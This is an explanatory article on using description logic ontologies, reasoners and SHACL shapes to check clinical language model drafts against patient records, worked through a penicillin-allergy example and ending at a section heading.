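# Description logic ontologies as checks on clinical language model outputs

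## What an ontology reasoner is and how it could check a clinical model

An ontology, in computer science, is a set of statements that define the classes and relations of some field. A medical ontology might include the statement that amoxicillin is a penicillin, or that viral pneumonia is pneumonia caused by a virus. If the statements are in a description logic, a formal language with exact rules of meaning, a program called a reasoner can work out what follows from them and whether any of them conflict. Medical informatics has used ontologies and reasoners for more than twenty years, mostly to keep very large clinical vocabularies organized and to help hospital software count a record of acute asthma as a record of asthma.

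Large language models are programs that generate text after training on enormous amounts of it. A clinical language model is one that clinicians, hospitals or patients use for medical work, such as answering questions, summarising records or drafting treatment plans. Its medical knowledge is stored in numerical parameters, and *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models* (Chang and Sung, 2024) points out that this knowledge is hard to verify or change. Its output also sometimes includes fluent statements that are false. By contrast, anyone who can read an ontology's notation can inspect it one statement at a time, and a reasoner draws the same conclusions from it on every run.

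One proposal is to translate a language model's output into the ontology's language, test it with the reasoner, and hold back or correct whatever fails. The component that does the testing is called a constraint layer. A system that joins a neural model to explicit rules or to an ontology in this way is called a neurosymbolic pipeline.

### A small ontology for penicillin allergy

Most description logics have the same building blocks, which *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (2019) lists as individuals, concepts and roles. An individual is a particular thing, such as a patient. A concept, or class, is a set of things, such as all penicillins. A role, or relation, links one individual to another, such as a patient to a drug. The term "class" comes from OWL, the Web Ontology Language, the web standard for writing ontologies of this kind. One version,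 OWL 2 DL, is based on a description logic called SROIQ, and most description logics in common use are parts of SROIQ.

Three axioms are enough to show how the whole thing works. An axiom is a statement that the ontology takes as true.

| Axiom | In English |
|---|---|
| Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin | Every amoxicillin product is a penicillin. |
| ∃allergicTo.Penicillin ⊓ ∃prescribed.Penicillin ⊑ AllergyConflict | Anyone with an allergy to some penicillin and a prescription for some penicillin has an allergy conflict. |
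| AllergyConflict ⊓ CheckedSafe ⊑ ⊥ | Nobody both has an allergy conflict and counts as checked safe. |

The symbol ⊑ means "every … is a …". The symbol ⊓ means "and", so A ⊓ B is the class of things that belong to both A and B. The expression ∃allergicTo.Penicillin is the class of all individuals that have the allergicTo relation to at least one penicillin. The symbol ⊥ is the empty class, so writing a combination of classes to the left of ⊑ ⊥ states that the combination has no members. CheckedSafe is the class of patients whose prescriptions a person or system has declared free of problems. The ontology includes it so that a false declaration can produce a contradiction.

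The two penicillins in the second axiom need not be the same drug, so a patient who once reacted to one penicillin and now has a prescription for another falls under AllergyConflict. The axiom therefore includes a medical judgement that a reaction to one penicillin is reason for caution with all of them. Such judgements are difficult for drugs in general. SNOMED International's *Enabling Clinical Decision Support* warns that there is no well-defined threshold of chemical similarity at which software should raise a cross-reactivity alert, and that reliable checking generally needs a knowledge source outside the terminology. A reasoner works out the consequences of the judgement written into the axiom but cannot determine whether that judgement is right.

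All three axioms are general: they are about classes, and they would hold in any hospital. General axioms make up the TBox (T for "terminological"). Facts about particular individuals make up the ABox (A for "assertional"), and *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) gives their two forms, A(x) for "x is an A" and r(x, y) for "x has relation r to y". A teaching scenario in SNOMED International's *Examples* supplies a patient. This person has a penicillin allergy on record, has since received a new aortic valve, and needs antibiotic cover for a dental procedure. A physician who has not treated the patient before orders amoxicillin, 2 g by mouth. In the notation of the small ontology, the ABox is:

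- (∃allergicTo.Penicillin)(patient1): patient1 is allergic to some penicillin.
- prescribed(patient1, drug1): patient1 has a prescription for drug1.
- Amoxicillin(drug1): drug1 is an amoxicillin product.

### How a reasoner gets from axioms to conclusions

Description logic defines meaning through interpretations. An interpretation is an imaginary world made up of a collection of things and a mapping that assigns one thing to each individual name, a set of things to each class name, and a set of pairs of things to each relation name. An interpretation satisfies Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin if everything in its amoxicillin set is also in its penicillin set. It satisfies Amoxicillin(drug1) if the thing named drug1 is in the amoxicillin set.

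An ontology is consistent if at least one interpretation satisfies all its axioms and facts, and inconsistent if none does. It entails a statement if the statement is true in every interpretation that satisfies the axioms and facts. (Logicians call such an interpretation a "model", which is unrelated to a language model.) Entailment also applies to statements about classes alone. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) describes subsumption checking, one of the main tasks of a reasoner, as deciding whether one class lies inside another in every interpretation that satisfies the TBox.

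In the dental patient example, drug1 is amoxicillin and therefore a penicillin. Because patient1 has a prescription for drug1, patient1 belongs to ∃prescribed.Penicillin. The record already places patient1 in ∃allergicTo.Penicillin, so the second axiom puts patient1 in AllergyConflict, a fact the ontology entails even though nobody entered it.

The ontology is still consistent at this point, because an allergic patient can be given a bad prescription. Adding the statement CheckedSafe(patient1) makes it inconsistent. patient1 would then have to belong to a class that can have no members, and no interpretation can satisfy that requirement. People who maintain ontologies usually look for such classes because they tend to result from modelling mistakes, but in this small ontology the impossible combination is deliberate.

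Reasoners such as HermiT, Pellet and FaCT++ use tableau methods, because there are infinitely many imaginable worlds and a program cannot check them one by one. The program tries to build a single world in which every statement holds, adding whatever the axioms require at each stage. It abandons an attempt when it meets a clash, such as a thing that both is and is not a penicillin. If every attempt ends in a clash, the ontology is inconsistent. The same procedure tests entailment. To find out whether patient1 has an allergy conflict, the program adds the statement that patient1 does not have one. If every attempt then ends in a clash, the ontology entails that patient1 has a conflict.

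Description logic systems are usually sound, meaning that whatever they derive does follow, and complete, meaning that they derive everything that follows. They can often also explain a contradiction by giving a minimal set of statements that cannot all be true. For the dental patient, that set contains the three axioms, the allergy, the two facts about the prescription and the label CheckedSafe. Removing any one of these seven statements removes the contradiction. A clinician could read the list in half a minute, but nobody could read a language model's parameters that quickly.

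Description logic works under the open-world assumption, which treats whatever the axioms and facts don't settle as unknown. Suppose patient2 also has a prescription for amoxicillin, and the record contains nothing about allergies. Ordinary database software would treat the blank as a "no". In description logic, patient2 has a penicillin allergy in some satisfying worlds and not in others, so the ontology entails neither that there is a conflict nor that there is none. This suits medicine fairly well, because an empty allergy field may only mean that nobody asked. It also means that a claim can be contradicted, supported or undetermined, so the absence of a contradiction is weak reassurance.

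### The medical vocabularies behind a real check

A working constraint layer would need many thousands of axioms and a way to recognise drugs and diseases under all their names. Its builders would start from existing resources.

SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary of clinical terms, such as disorders, findings, procedures and substances. Health record systems use it to store clinicians' entries in searchable form. Each concept has an identifier and formal links to other concepts. Viral pneumonia, for example, is defined as a pneumonia whose causative agent is a virus. SNOMED International's *Introduction to SNOMED CT* names description logic as the vocabulary's formal foundation. SNOMED CT's editors use a reasoner to compute the concept hierarchy, and a new edition appears every month.

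RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, gives standard names and identifiers to the drugs available in the United States. Pharmacy systems write the same tablet in many ways. The library's *RxNorm Overview* shows "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET" both mapped to "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet", identifier 198013. RxNorm also links each product to its ingredients, strengths and dose forms.

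MED-RT is a terminology of drug classes and drug relations from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It links an ingredient to its mechanism of action, the diseases it may treat or prevent, and the conditions and co-administered drugs that make it inadvisable. According to the department's *Medication Reference Terminology (MED-RT) Documentation* (2018), each relation is labeled with the authority that asserted it and conflicting assertions can coexist, so anyone who loads MED-RT into a reasoner has to choose which authority to follow.

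NDF-RT, the National Drug File – Reference Terminology, is the predecessor of MED-RT. The department began it in 2001 as a description logic version of its drug formulary. Much of the published research on reasoning about drug classes uses it.

The UMLS, or Unified Medical Language System, links the vocabularies to one another. Its central component, the Metathesaurus, groups the names that different vocabularies use for the same concept. The May 2026 release holds about 3.53 million concepts from 195 source vocabularies, according to the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). The Metathesaurus is useful for finding the code for a phrase and for matching a code in one system to its counterpart in another.

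Only the first axiom of the small ontology belongs in SNOMED CT, whose definitions are limited to what is always true about the meaning of a concept. Being a penicillin is part of the meaning of amoxicillin, but that an allergic patient should not take it is medical advice. Existing decision support software keeps such advice in separate rules. SNOMED International's *Overview* of clinical decision support gives the example of digoxin, a heart drug. SNOMED CT supplies the codes for the drug and for low serum potassium, and a rule in a separate knowledge base triggers an alert to the physician when both are present. MED-RT's contraindication relations supply some of this advice, but a constraint layer's builders would still have to turn them into axioms like the second and third in the table. All of these resources have gaps.

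### The proposed check, step by step

Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025) built a prototype of almost exactly this check in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, using a toy ontology of engines and their parts instead of a medical one. The dental patient can replace the engines as the example.

1. The language model writes. Suppose a physician asks for a plan and the draft reads: "Give amoxicillin 2 g by mouth before the procedure. There are no contraindications."

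2. A program extracts the claims. It splits the draft into separate statements that can be true or false: the patient is to receive amoxicillin, the dose is 2 g, the route is oral, nothing speaks against the drug. This takes more than spotting drug names, because "avoid amoxicillin" and "give amoxicillin" contain the same one. A claim that drops out here never reaches the reasoner.

3. A program maps the claims to logic. Part of the job is entity linking, which means matching a phrase in free text to the right concept in a terminology, for instance "amoxicillin" to SNOMED CT concept 27658006. The rest is to give the claim a logical form. The order becomes prescribed(patient1, drug1) and Amoxicillin(drug1), and the reassurance becomes CheckedSafe(patient1).

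4. The reasoner tests the claims together with the patient's facts. The facts come from the health record, where a coded entry can be translated fairly directly: the SNOMED CT concept for an allergy to amoxicillin, for example, has amoxicillin as its causative agent. The program adds the claims to the ontology temporarily and runs the reasoner, which in this case finds the contradiction between the seven statements.

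5. The constraint layer acts on the result. It can pass the draft, flag it for the clinician, return it to the language model for revision, or withhold it.

The third step was manageable for Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti because their domain was tiny. They used one relation, which component causes which engine to fail, and listed every statement their ontology could express about it. They then generated paraphrases of each statement from templates and trained a simple classifier to match a new sentence to a statement on the list. For example, the classifier matched "Battery causes failure of oil engine" to a link between a battery and an oil engine. There is no short list of the statements that clinical prose could contain, and they acknowledge that their method would need significant improvement to handle complex language.

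The fourth step adds the claim only temporarily because the reasoner would treat a claim left in the ontology as a fact. For example, patient2 has a prescription for amoxicillin and a blank allergy field. If the language model calls the prescription safe, the reasoner finds no contradiction. But if CheckedSafe(patient2) stays in the ontology, the reasoner can infer that patient2 has no allergy conflict and, since the prescription is for a penicillin, that patient2 is not allergic to any penicillin. The ontology would then treat this as a medical fact about the patient, based on the language model's unsupported claim. The constraint layer therefore has to keep claims under test separate from recorded facts and remove those claims after the test.

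A check that only looks for inconsistency can also miss an allergy conflict. If the draft had recommended amoxicillin but left out the sentence about contraindications, there would be no CheckedSafe claim, and the ontology would stay consistent. To catch the conflict, the constraint layer must also test whether the ontology entails AllergyConflict(patient1).

In the engine prototype, the reasoner's explanation of the conflict goes into a new prompt and the language model writes another draft, a loop that can repeat. For the dental patient, the revised draft might recommend an antibiotic from another class. It might equally keep the amoxicillin and delete the sentence about contraindications, which removes the contradiction but leaves the patient in the same danger. The people who run the system have to decide whether to trust a revision, warn the clinician or block the text.

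Hospitals already have software that performs the last part of this check. In the simplest case in SNOMED International's *Overview*, a clinician prescribes amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy on record, and the system displays an alert. The clinician picks the drug from an order form that maps to codes, so no program needs to extract claims from prose or translate them into logic, as it would for a language model's output.

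### Prompts, retrieval and checking afterwards

Most research that combines medical ontologies with language models uses the ontology to help shape the model's output, not to check the output afterwards. This is true of all three approaches in Chang and Sung's review of 37 studies, from a search covering 2018 to 2023, that integrated SNOMED CT into a language model. Twenty-eight studies added SNOMED CT content to the model's inputs, mainly by using its concept descriptions to expand the training text. Five added a separate module that fused the ontology's content with the model's own representations, and five retrieved content from SNOMED CT while the model was running (one study can count under more than one approach). Most of the studies used BERT, a language model from 2018, or its relatives, so the review is a much better guide to ways of combining ontologies and language models than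 to what current models can do.

Pasting ontology text into the prompt is the simplest method, and it has the same limitation. A developer can put "amoxicillin is a penicillin" and "do not give penicillins to patients with a penicillin allergy" before every question. This may well improve the answers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be consistent with either sentence.

Retrieval from a knowledge graph is more selective. A knowledge graph is a network of stated facts that link entities, such as "amoxicillin, may treat, sinusitis", often without axioms to reason from. A program looks up the facts relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. When it looks up passages from documents instead, the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Either way, the language model writes the final text after the retrieval, and that text can omit, garble or contradict the retrieved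 facts. A constraint layer, by contrast, is a separate program that checks the text after the model has written it and can block it.

Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti argue that the logical check is more rigorous than retrieval because it tests statements against axioms and does not depend on retrieved text that may be flawed. This argument is only partly convincing, because the people who write axioms can also make mistakes, and a reasoner applies a wrong axiom as strictly as a correct one. Still, the check applies the axioms to every claim that reaches it and can list the statements behind each rejection. Developers can also combine the two methods. A system can retrieve the patient's allergies and put them in the prompt, so that the first draft is more likely to be sound, and then test the draft against the same allergies before a clinician sees it.

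## What logic can say about a claim: contradicted, supported or undetermined

A reasoner can reach one of three verdicts on a claim from a language model's draft. Let K stand for everything the reasoner takes as given: the general axioms plus the facts in one patient's record. Let c be the claim after its translation into logic, and let K ∪ {c} be K with the claim added. If K is itself consistent, exactly one of the following holds:

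- c is contradicted if K ∪ {c} is inconsistent. No interpretation that satisfies K makes the claim true.
- c is supported if K entails c. Every interpretation that satisfies K makes the claim true.
- c is undetermined otherwise. Some interpretations that satisfy K make the claim true and others make it false.

A program can find the verdict with two consistency tests, one with the claim added to K and one with its negation, ¬c.

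| K with c added | K with ¬c added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| inconsistent | consistent | contradicted |
| consistent | inconsistent | supported |
| consistent | consistent | undetermined |
| inconsistent | inconsistent | none, because K was already inconsistent |

The last row follows because a claim is either true or false in any interpretation. If an interpretation satisfied K, it would also satisfy either c or ¬c, so one of the two tests would come out consistent. Two inconsistent results therefore mean that K itself is inconsistent, and they give no information about the claim.

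### Three claims about the dental patient

The dental patient's case includes a contradicted claim, a supported claim and an undetermined claim. K contains the small ontology's three axioms, patient1's penicillin allergy and the prescription for drug1, which is an amoxicillin product.

The claim "patient1 has a prescription for a penicillin" is supported. To show this, the reasoner adds the claim's negation to K: patient1 has no prescription for any penicillin. Since patient1 has a prescription for drug1, it follows that drug1 is not a penicillin. But drug1 is amoxicillin, and every amoxicillin product is a penicillin. No interpretation can satisfy both K and the negation, so K entails the claim.

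"patient1 counts as checked safe" is contradicted, because K already places patient1 in AllergyConflict, which can share no member with CheckedSafe.

Two small imaginary worlds are enough to prove that the claim "patient1 has asthma" is undetermined. Each contains only a person, named patient1, and a drug, named drug1. The drug is both an amoxicillin product and a penicillin. The person is allergic to it, has a prescription for it and belongs to AllergyConflict, and nobody belongs to CheckedSafe. Both worlds satisfy every axiom and fact in K, but the person has asthma in only one of them. K therefore entails neither the claim nor its negation. Only a new fact or axiom could change that, because the result doesn't depend on how fast the reasoner is or how long it runs.

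All three verdicts are relative to K. If a clerk entered the allergy in the wrong patient's chart, the reasoner will still infer an allergy conflict. Adding facts can't correct the mistake, because description logic is monotonic, meaning that a larger K entails everything the smaller one did. If patient1 later takes amoxicillin without any reaction, adding that fact leaves the conflict in place until someone removes the allergy entry.

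### Clinicians find the distinction hard

Fact-checkers that use no formal logic need similar verdicts. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a hospital summary into separate statements and retrieves related passages from the patient's health record. A language model then labels each statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. "Not Supported" covers statements that the record contradicts and those it supports only in part, so the labels don't exactly match the logical verdicts.

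In one example, a generated summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. VeriFact labeled the claim Not Supported. A description logic reasoner would probably return "undetermined" instead, because an intubation can have more than one reason unless an axiom limits it to one.

Three clinicians labeled each of the study's 13,290 statements, which came from summaries for 100 patients. They agreed on 88.5% of single-fact statements from generated summaries. Agreement was only 31 to 34% among statements that at least one clinician had labeled Not Supported, and 31 to 51% among those that at least one had labeled Not Addressed. Some of this drop comes from the measure, since selecting statements with a rare label also selects disagreements. Even so, the clinicians evidently had trouble telling whether a statement conflicted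 with the record or was just not covered by it. VeriFact also confused the two in the septic shock case. It labeled the patient's cardiomyopathy Not Supported because the retrieved passages did not mention it, which is the definition of Not Addressed.

A reasoner determines exactly whether an ontology contradicts a claim, supports it or leaves it undetermined, and it gives the same result every time. However, it assesses the claim as translated into logic, so a translation error can let an incorrect claim pass the check.

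### Why a consistency test passes invented facts

The engine prototype by Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti runs only the first of the two tests and marks any consistent answer as validated. A medical version would validate "patient1 has asthma". It would also validate "patient1 had a stroke in 2019" and "patient1 takes warfarin", as long as nothing in K rules them out. Their evaluation could not reveal this weakness because they chose only test sentences that their ontology makes either true or false.

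How much a consistency test catches depends on how much negative information K contains. If the builders deleted the axiom that makes AllergyConflict and CheckedSafe disjoint, everything left in K would be positive, meaning that it only puts things into classes or links them by relations. All of K would then be true in a world with just one thing in it, which has every name, belongs to every class and stands in every relation to itself. Any further positive claim would also be true in that world, so the reasoner could never find a contradiction, whatever patients, drugs and diseases the language model made up.

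Also running the second test solves the problem for claims about the patient's history. The constraint layer then passes such a claim only if K entails it, so the claims about asthma, stroke and warfarin all fail.

The same rule does not suit every sentence in a draft. "Give amoxicillin" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, and no health record entails an order that the model has only just proposed. Chung and colleagues found that almost 20% of the sentences they extracted from summaries written by doctors did not make a statement that anyone could evaluate, mostly because they were incomplete or vague, but some were orders or questions. For a proposed order, the useful test is to add the corresponding prescription to K and see which warnings follow.

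If a patient first mentions chest pain during today's visit, a correct summary of the visit will contain a claim that the older record does not support. Chung and colleagues note that a statement they label Not Addressed is either a hallucination or new information that the clinician wants to add. Logic can't distinguish between the two, so someone who was at the visit has to decide which it is.

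### Treating the record as complete

Another limit of entailment under the open-world assumption is that it can rarely settle negative claims. A summary might correctly state that the patient has never had a stroke, but few records explicitly document this. The claim is therefore undetermined, as is nearly every other "no history of" claim. The alternative is the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the record as false. If the record has no entry for stroke or asthma, the claim that the patient never had a stroke is then supported, and a claim of asthma counts as false.

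SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a standard way to run such checks. Bonino's *Shapes Constraint Language* (2022) lists the closed-world assumption among SHACL's basic features. SHACL works on data in RDF, a web format that stores facts as three-part statements such as "patient1, prescribed, drug1". The World Wide Web Consortium adopted SHACL as a standard in 2017, and its *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a working draft of a new version.

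A SHACL check compares the data with a set of shapes. A shape has a name, a target that selects the items to examine, and a constraint that those items must meet. *A Review of SHACL* (Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2021) gives the example of a shape that requires every employee to have at least one office number. Anne is an employee with no office number in the data, so the validation report lists a violation. A client without an office number causes no violation, because the shape targets only employees.

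Given the axiom "every employee has some office number" and the fact that Anne is an employee, an OWL reasoner infers that Anne has an office number, even though none has been entered. The shape, which expresses the same requirement, reports the missing number as a violation.

A constraint layer could use SHACL to catch invented medical conditions. Suppose a program stores the conditions in the draft under one relation, claimedCondition, and those in the health record under another, recordedCondition. A SHACL constraint can require the two relations to have the same values for each patient. If the draft lists asthma for patient1 and the record does not, the draft fails. It also fails if it leaves out a recorded condition, which is useful for a full problem list but a problem for a short note about a dental visit, which doesn't need to list every condition.

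SHACL does not replace the reasoner. It can follow a simple subclass link from amoxicillin to penicillin if the data include one, but it would not infer on its own that patient1 belongs to AllergyConflict. The W3C draft makes support for further inference optional. A set of shapes can declare the inferences it requires, and a program that cannot provide them must report a failure.

The order in which the reasoner and the SHACL check run also matters. Pareti and Konstantinidis describe a company's data in which every employee must have a manager and every manager must have a department. Eve is a manager with a department, so the data pass. If an inference rule then adds that managers are employees, Eve becomes an employee without a manager and the data fail. Similarly, a hospital might require a written reason for every prescription that involves an allergy conflict. If the SHACL check runs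 first, nobody is in AllergyConflict yet, so the prescription for patient1 passes without a reason. The check finds the missing reason only if the reasoner has already run.

#### The price of a closed world

A closed-world check rejects true statements that nobody has recorded. VeriFact uses a language model rather than SHACL, but it also treats the record as everything known about the patient. Chung and colleagues explain that if a patient is new to a hospital and the old records have not arrived, VeriFact will label much of a correct summary Not Addressed. In their study, many statements in doctors' own summaries also lacked support, because the doctors had talked with patients and read notes from other wards, while the dataset contained mainly intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports.

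The opposite error, false reassurance, may be more dangerous. For example, patient2 has a prescription for amoxicillin and a blank allergy field. If the checker reads blank as "no", it accepts the claim "patient2 has no penicillin allergy" because nobody asked the patient. Reading blanks this way helps the checker reject invented conditions, but also makes it more likely to accept false reassurance.

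Builders can avoid this by requiring an entry instead of interpreting a blank. Some record systems already make the necessary distinction. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, the documentation for one hospital data interface, gives "no known allergies" its own code, while missing data means that nobody asked. A shape can require every patient with a penicillin prescription to have either a specific allergy entry or that code. patient2 has neither and therefore violates the shape, so a nurse can ask about allergies.

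It also seems sensible to close only the parts of the record that somebody keeps complete. These probably include a hospital's list of the drugs it gave during a stay, but not a patient's lifetime medical history.

### A contraindication is not a contradiction

A contraindication is a reason not to give a treatment. It is tempting to write it into the ontology as an impossibility:

∃allergicTo.Penicillin ⊓ ∃prescribed.Penicillin ⊑ ⊥

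Doctors sometimes prescribe penicillins to people with a penicillin allergy on record, either by mistake or on purpose. The axiom that nobody who is allergic to a penicillin has a prescription for one is therefore false, even though it would let a plain consistency test catch a dangerous order without a separate class of warnings.

The claim is weaker in health data standards. According to HL7, the organization behind the widely used FHIR format for health records, an adverse reaction entry records a clinical judgement that future exposure is a potential hazard. HL7 calls this a relative contraindication, meaning a doctor can still decide that the benefit is worth the risk.

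In *Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions*, Le, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied patients for whom doctors and pharmacists made that decision. The 169 patients had developed hives, swelling, shortness of breath or anaphylaxis after taking a penicillin at least ten years earlier. A pharmacist ordered 25 mg of amoxicillin and then, if nothing happened within 15 minutes, 250 mg more. No concerning symptoms occurred in 159 patients (94.1%), and the hospital removed the allergy from their charts. The other ten had mild reactions, and none needed epinephrine. Under the hospital's protocol, a patient who reacted kept the allergy label, so that patient's chart correctly contains both a penicillin allergy and an order for amoxicillin, a combination the axiom rules out.

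#### What happens when K is inconsistent

If K contains that axiom and one of those charts, no interpretation satisfies K. K then entails every statement, a result logicians call explosion. This follows from the definition of entailment, which requires an entailed statement to be true in every interpretation that satisfies K. When there are no such interpretations, there can be no exceptions. K therefore entails that the patient has asthma, that the patient does not have asthma, and that amoxicillin is a type of heart valve.

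The reasoner's procedure gives the same result. The allergy and the prescription already clash, so every test for entailment succeeds, whatever the claim.

If K is inconsistent, a constraint layer that first checks each claim for a contradiction rejects the whole draft, including the correct claims, while one that first checks for support passes the whole draft, including the invented claims. If a program loads the records of an entire ward into a single ontology, one patient with a deliberate amoxicillin order is enough to make the verdicts on all the other patients meaningless. A program should therefore test K for consistency before it checks any claim.

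The CheckedSafe class in the small ontology can cause the same problem, so it works only for claims under test. If a tired pharmacist approves a prescription that conflicts with an allergy, and the hospital loads that approval as a fact, K becomes inconsistent.

### Two ways to contain a conflict

One solution is to infer a warning, as the small ontology does with AllergyConflict. *GalenOWL* (Doulaverakis, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2012) describes a drug recommendation service, built on a Greek drug guide, that uses the same idea on a larger scale. The service contains 9,266 rules on when to give or avoid particular substances. Some conclude that a patient "canTake" a substance and others that the patient "cannotTake" it. Both conclusions can apply to the same patient, for example when a drug suits one disease and aggravates another.

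GalenOWL treats canTake and cannotTake as two separate relations, so cannotTake is not the logical negation of canTake. If a patient has both relations to the same substance, another rule adds a "hasSubstanceConflict" relation between them. The service lists these conflicts separately and leaves the substances out of its final recommendations. It also stores the text of each rule, so a user can trace which rules produced a result.

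This approach is limited because someone has to anticipate each type of conflict. A warning rule for penicillin allergies doesn't help if one hospital's record gives a patient's blood group as A and another's gives it as B. If an axiom allows each patient only one blood group, these records make K inconsistent, and K then entails every claim.

The other solution is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) combines such a logic with a language model. It builds on the philosopher Nuel Belnap's 1977 description of a computer that could keep reasoning sensibly with incomplete and conflicting information.

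In one version, the language model judges simple statements such as "Valium is nonaddictive". The system asks it separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. If the model can verify but not refute the statement, it counts as true, and if the model can refute but not verify it, it counts as false. If the model can do both, the result is a "glut", meaning conflicting evidence. If it can do neither, the result is a "gap". The system asks each question several times and stores the majority answer, so that the value stays fixed while the reasoner works.

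The reasoner avoids explosion by storing evidence for and against a statement separately. For each property P, it has a second property, P*, for evidence that P does not hold. If a drug has both P and P*, the reasoner marks this as a glut and continues.

Allen and colleagues tested this on 228 statements about drug safety, some of them deliberately false, such as a rule that all benzodiazepines are nonaddictive. The reasoner derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged them. The system found 92 gluts, where the rules led to one conclusion and the language model's answers to another. Twenty-five came from the conclusion that opioids are nonaddictive, and eleven from the conclusion that beta-blockers are safe in asthma. The full set of statements remained satisfiable, so the reasoner could still draw conclusions from the uncontested ones.

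This is close to the reverse of a constraint layer, since the language model checks the rules. That can be useful because a reasoner cannot detect a wrong axiom that contradicts nothing else in the ontology, while the language model's broader knowledge may expose it. But a clinical checker built this way would depend on the type of system it is supposed to check. Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoning rules remain sound and complete with a language model as the judge. The proof covers the steps from the judge's answers to the conclusions, but not whether the answers are right.

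The researchers also tested the judges on two sets of 400 general question-and-answer pairs. The three larger models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave a definite verdict on about 59% of the pairs. Their F1 scores on those pairs, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, were 0.70 and 0.74. When forced to answer yes or no on every pair, they scored 0.63 and 0.66. In about 30% of cases the models both verified and refuted the same answer. Newer models would probably do much better, so the lasting result is that the judges' verdicts were more reliable when they were allowed to abstain.

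Paraconsistent logics give up some ordinary inferences. A doctor might reason that a rash comes from either amoxicillin or a virus, that it doesn't come from a virus, and that it therefore comes from amoxicillin. This doesn't follow in Belnap's approach, because the evidence about the virus may be a glut, with some evidence for it and some against. Both premises can then hold without any evidence for amoxicillin. Allen and colleagues also note that their logic is only semi-decidable, so the reasoner may never finish on some questions, whereas description logics guarantee an answer.

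For contraindications, the warning class looks like the better choice because the conflicts are known in advance, a clinician has to see them, and standard reasoners can find them. Paraconsistent reasoning is more useful for errors in K that nobody predicted, though even then many hospitals might prefer to find and correct the conflicting entries.

### Treatments the draft leaves out

All the checks so far start with a claim in the draft. Suppose patient3 has an artificial aortic valve, needs antibiotic cover for a dental procedure and has no allergies. The draft recommends paracetamol for the pain and does not mention an antibiotic. "Give paracetamol" conflicts with nothing, and there is no claim about antibiotics to translate. The draft therefore passes every check, even though the missing antibiotic could be the most important part of the plan.

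The ontology can catch this only if it states that the treatment is required. The obvious axiom is:

NeedsCover ⊑ ∃prescribed.Antibiotic

Everyone who needs cover has a prescription for some antibiotic. This still produces no conflict, because under the open-world assumption the reasoner infers that patient3 has an antibiotic prescription that nobody has entered, just as it inferred that Anne has an office number. To get a contradiction, the program would also have to add that paracetamol is patient3's only prescription and that paracetamol is not an antibiotic.

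With those additions the reasoner finds an inconsistency, but the axiom repeats the mistake of treating a contraindication as an impossibility. Some patients need a drug and don't get it, and a true record of such a patient would make K inconsistent. In a better design, the ontology infers who belongs to NeedsCover, and a SHACL shape requires every member of that class to have at least one antibiotic in the plan. patient3 then appears in the validation report, and K remains consistent.

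Medicine already has lists of such requirements. The START criteria identify drugs that older patients should be taking but are not, and the companion STOPP criteria identify drugs they should probably avoid. The 2023 version has 57 START criteria and 133 STOPP criteria, according to *Deprescribing*. *The Effects of Pharmacist Intervention on Emergency Department Visits* describes START as a list of diagnoses for which doctors should always begin drug treatment unless it is contraindicated.

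A requirement to give a drug if the patient has no contraindication is awkward to check in description logic. Under the open-world assumption, a record that lists no contraindication does not entail that there is none, so the requirement would almost never apply. The program has to treat this part of the record as complete too, and it will then sometimes call for a drug that the patient has an unrecorded reason to avoid. It should therefore present the result as a question for the clinician.

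Logic cannot detect an omission unless someone has written a rule for it. *Majority of drug-related problems identified during medication review* compared the criteria with problems that reviewers had found in patients' medication. Of 127 untreated conditions, START covered 52, or 41%. A rule also needs data. In a Swedish study based on national registers, *Potentially inappropriate prescribing in polymedicated older adults with atrial fibrillation and multimorbidity*, the researchers could apply only 20 of the 34 START criteria in the version they used. If a diagnosis is missing from the record, the patient is never placed in the class that requires the treatment, so the shape does not check that patient.

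## What decidable reasoning guarantees and what it cannot express

Whether a claim is contradicted, supported or undetermined depends only on the ontology, the patient's record and the claim itself. Three terms describe how reliably a program can find the answer. A yes-or-no problem, here whether an ontology entails a statement, is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer, whatever the input. A program is sound if it derives only what follows from the ontology, and complete if it derives everything that follows. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a program that derives nothing is sound and one that derives every possible statement is complete.

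An unsound reasoner could accept an invented diagnosis as supported, and an incomplete one could miss an allergy conflict without warning the clinician. If the reasoning problem were undecidable, the program might run forever on some drafts, and nobody watching it could tell whether a long check would ever finish. Decidability means that every check can be made to finish, but some may still be slow. A constraint layer therefore needs a time limit, and a draft that reaches the limit should count as unchecked.

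These guarantees are relative to the axioms, which may be medically wrong. The January 2005 release of SNOMED CT entailed that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand, an example examined by Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008) in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*. The reasoner derived this correctly, because SNOMED CT's editors had defined hand amputation as an amputation located in a "hand structure", a concept that covered the hand and all its parts, including the fingers. The same pattern works well for injuries, because an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. But for a patient who had had one finger amputated, a constraint layer built on that release would have marked "this patient has had a hand amputated" as supported.

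### EL++ and SROIQ

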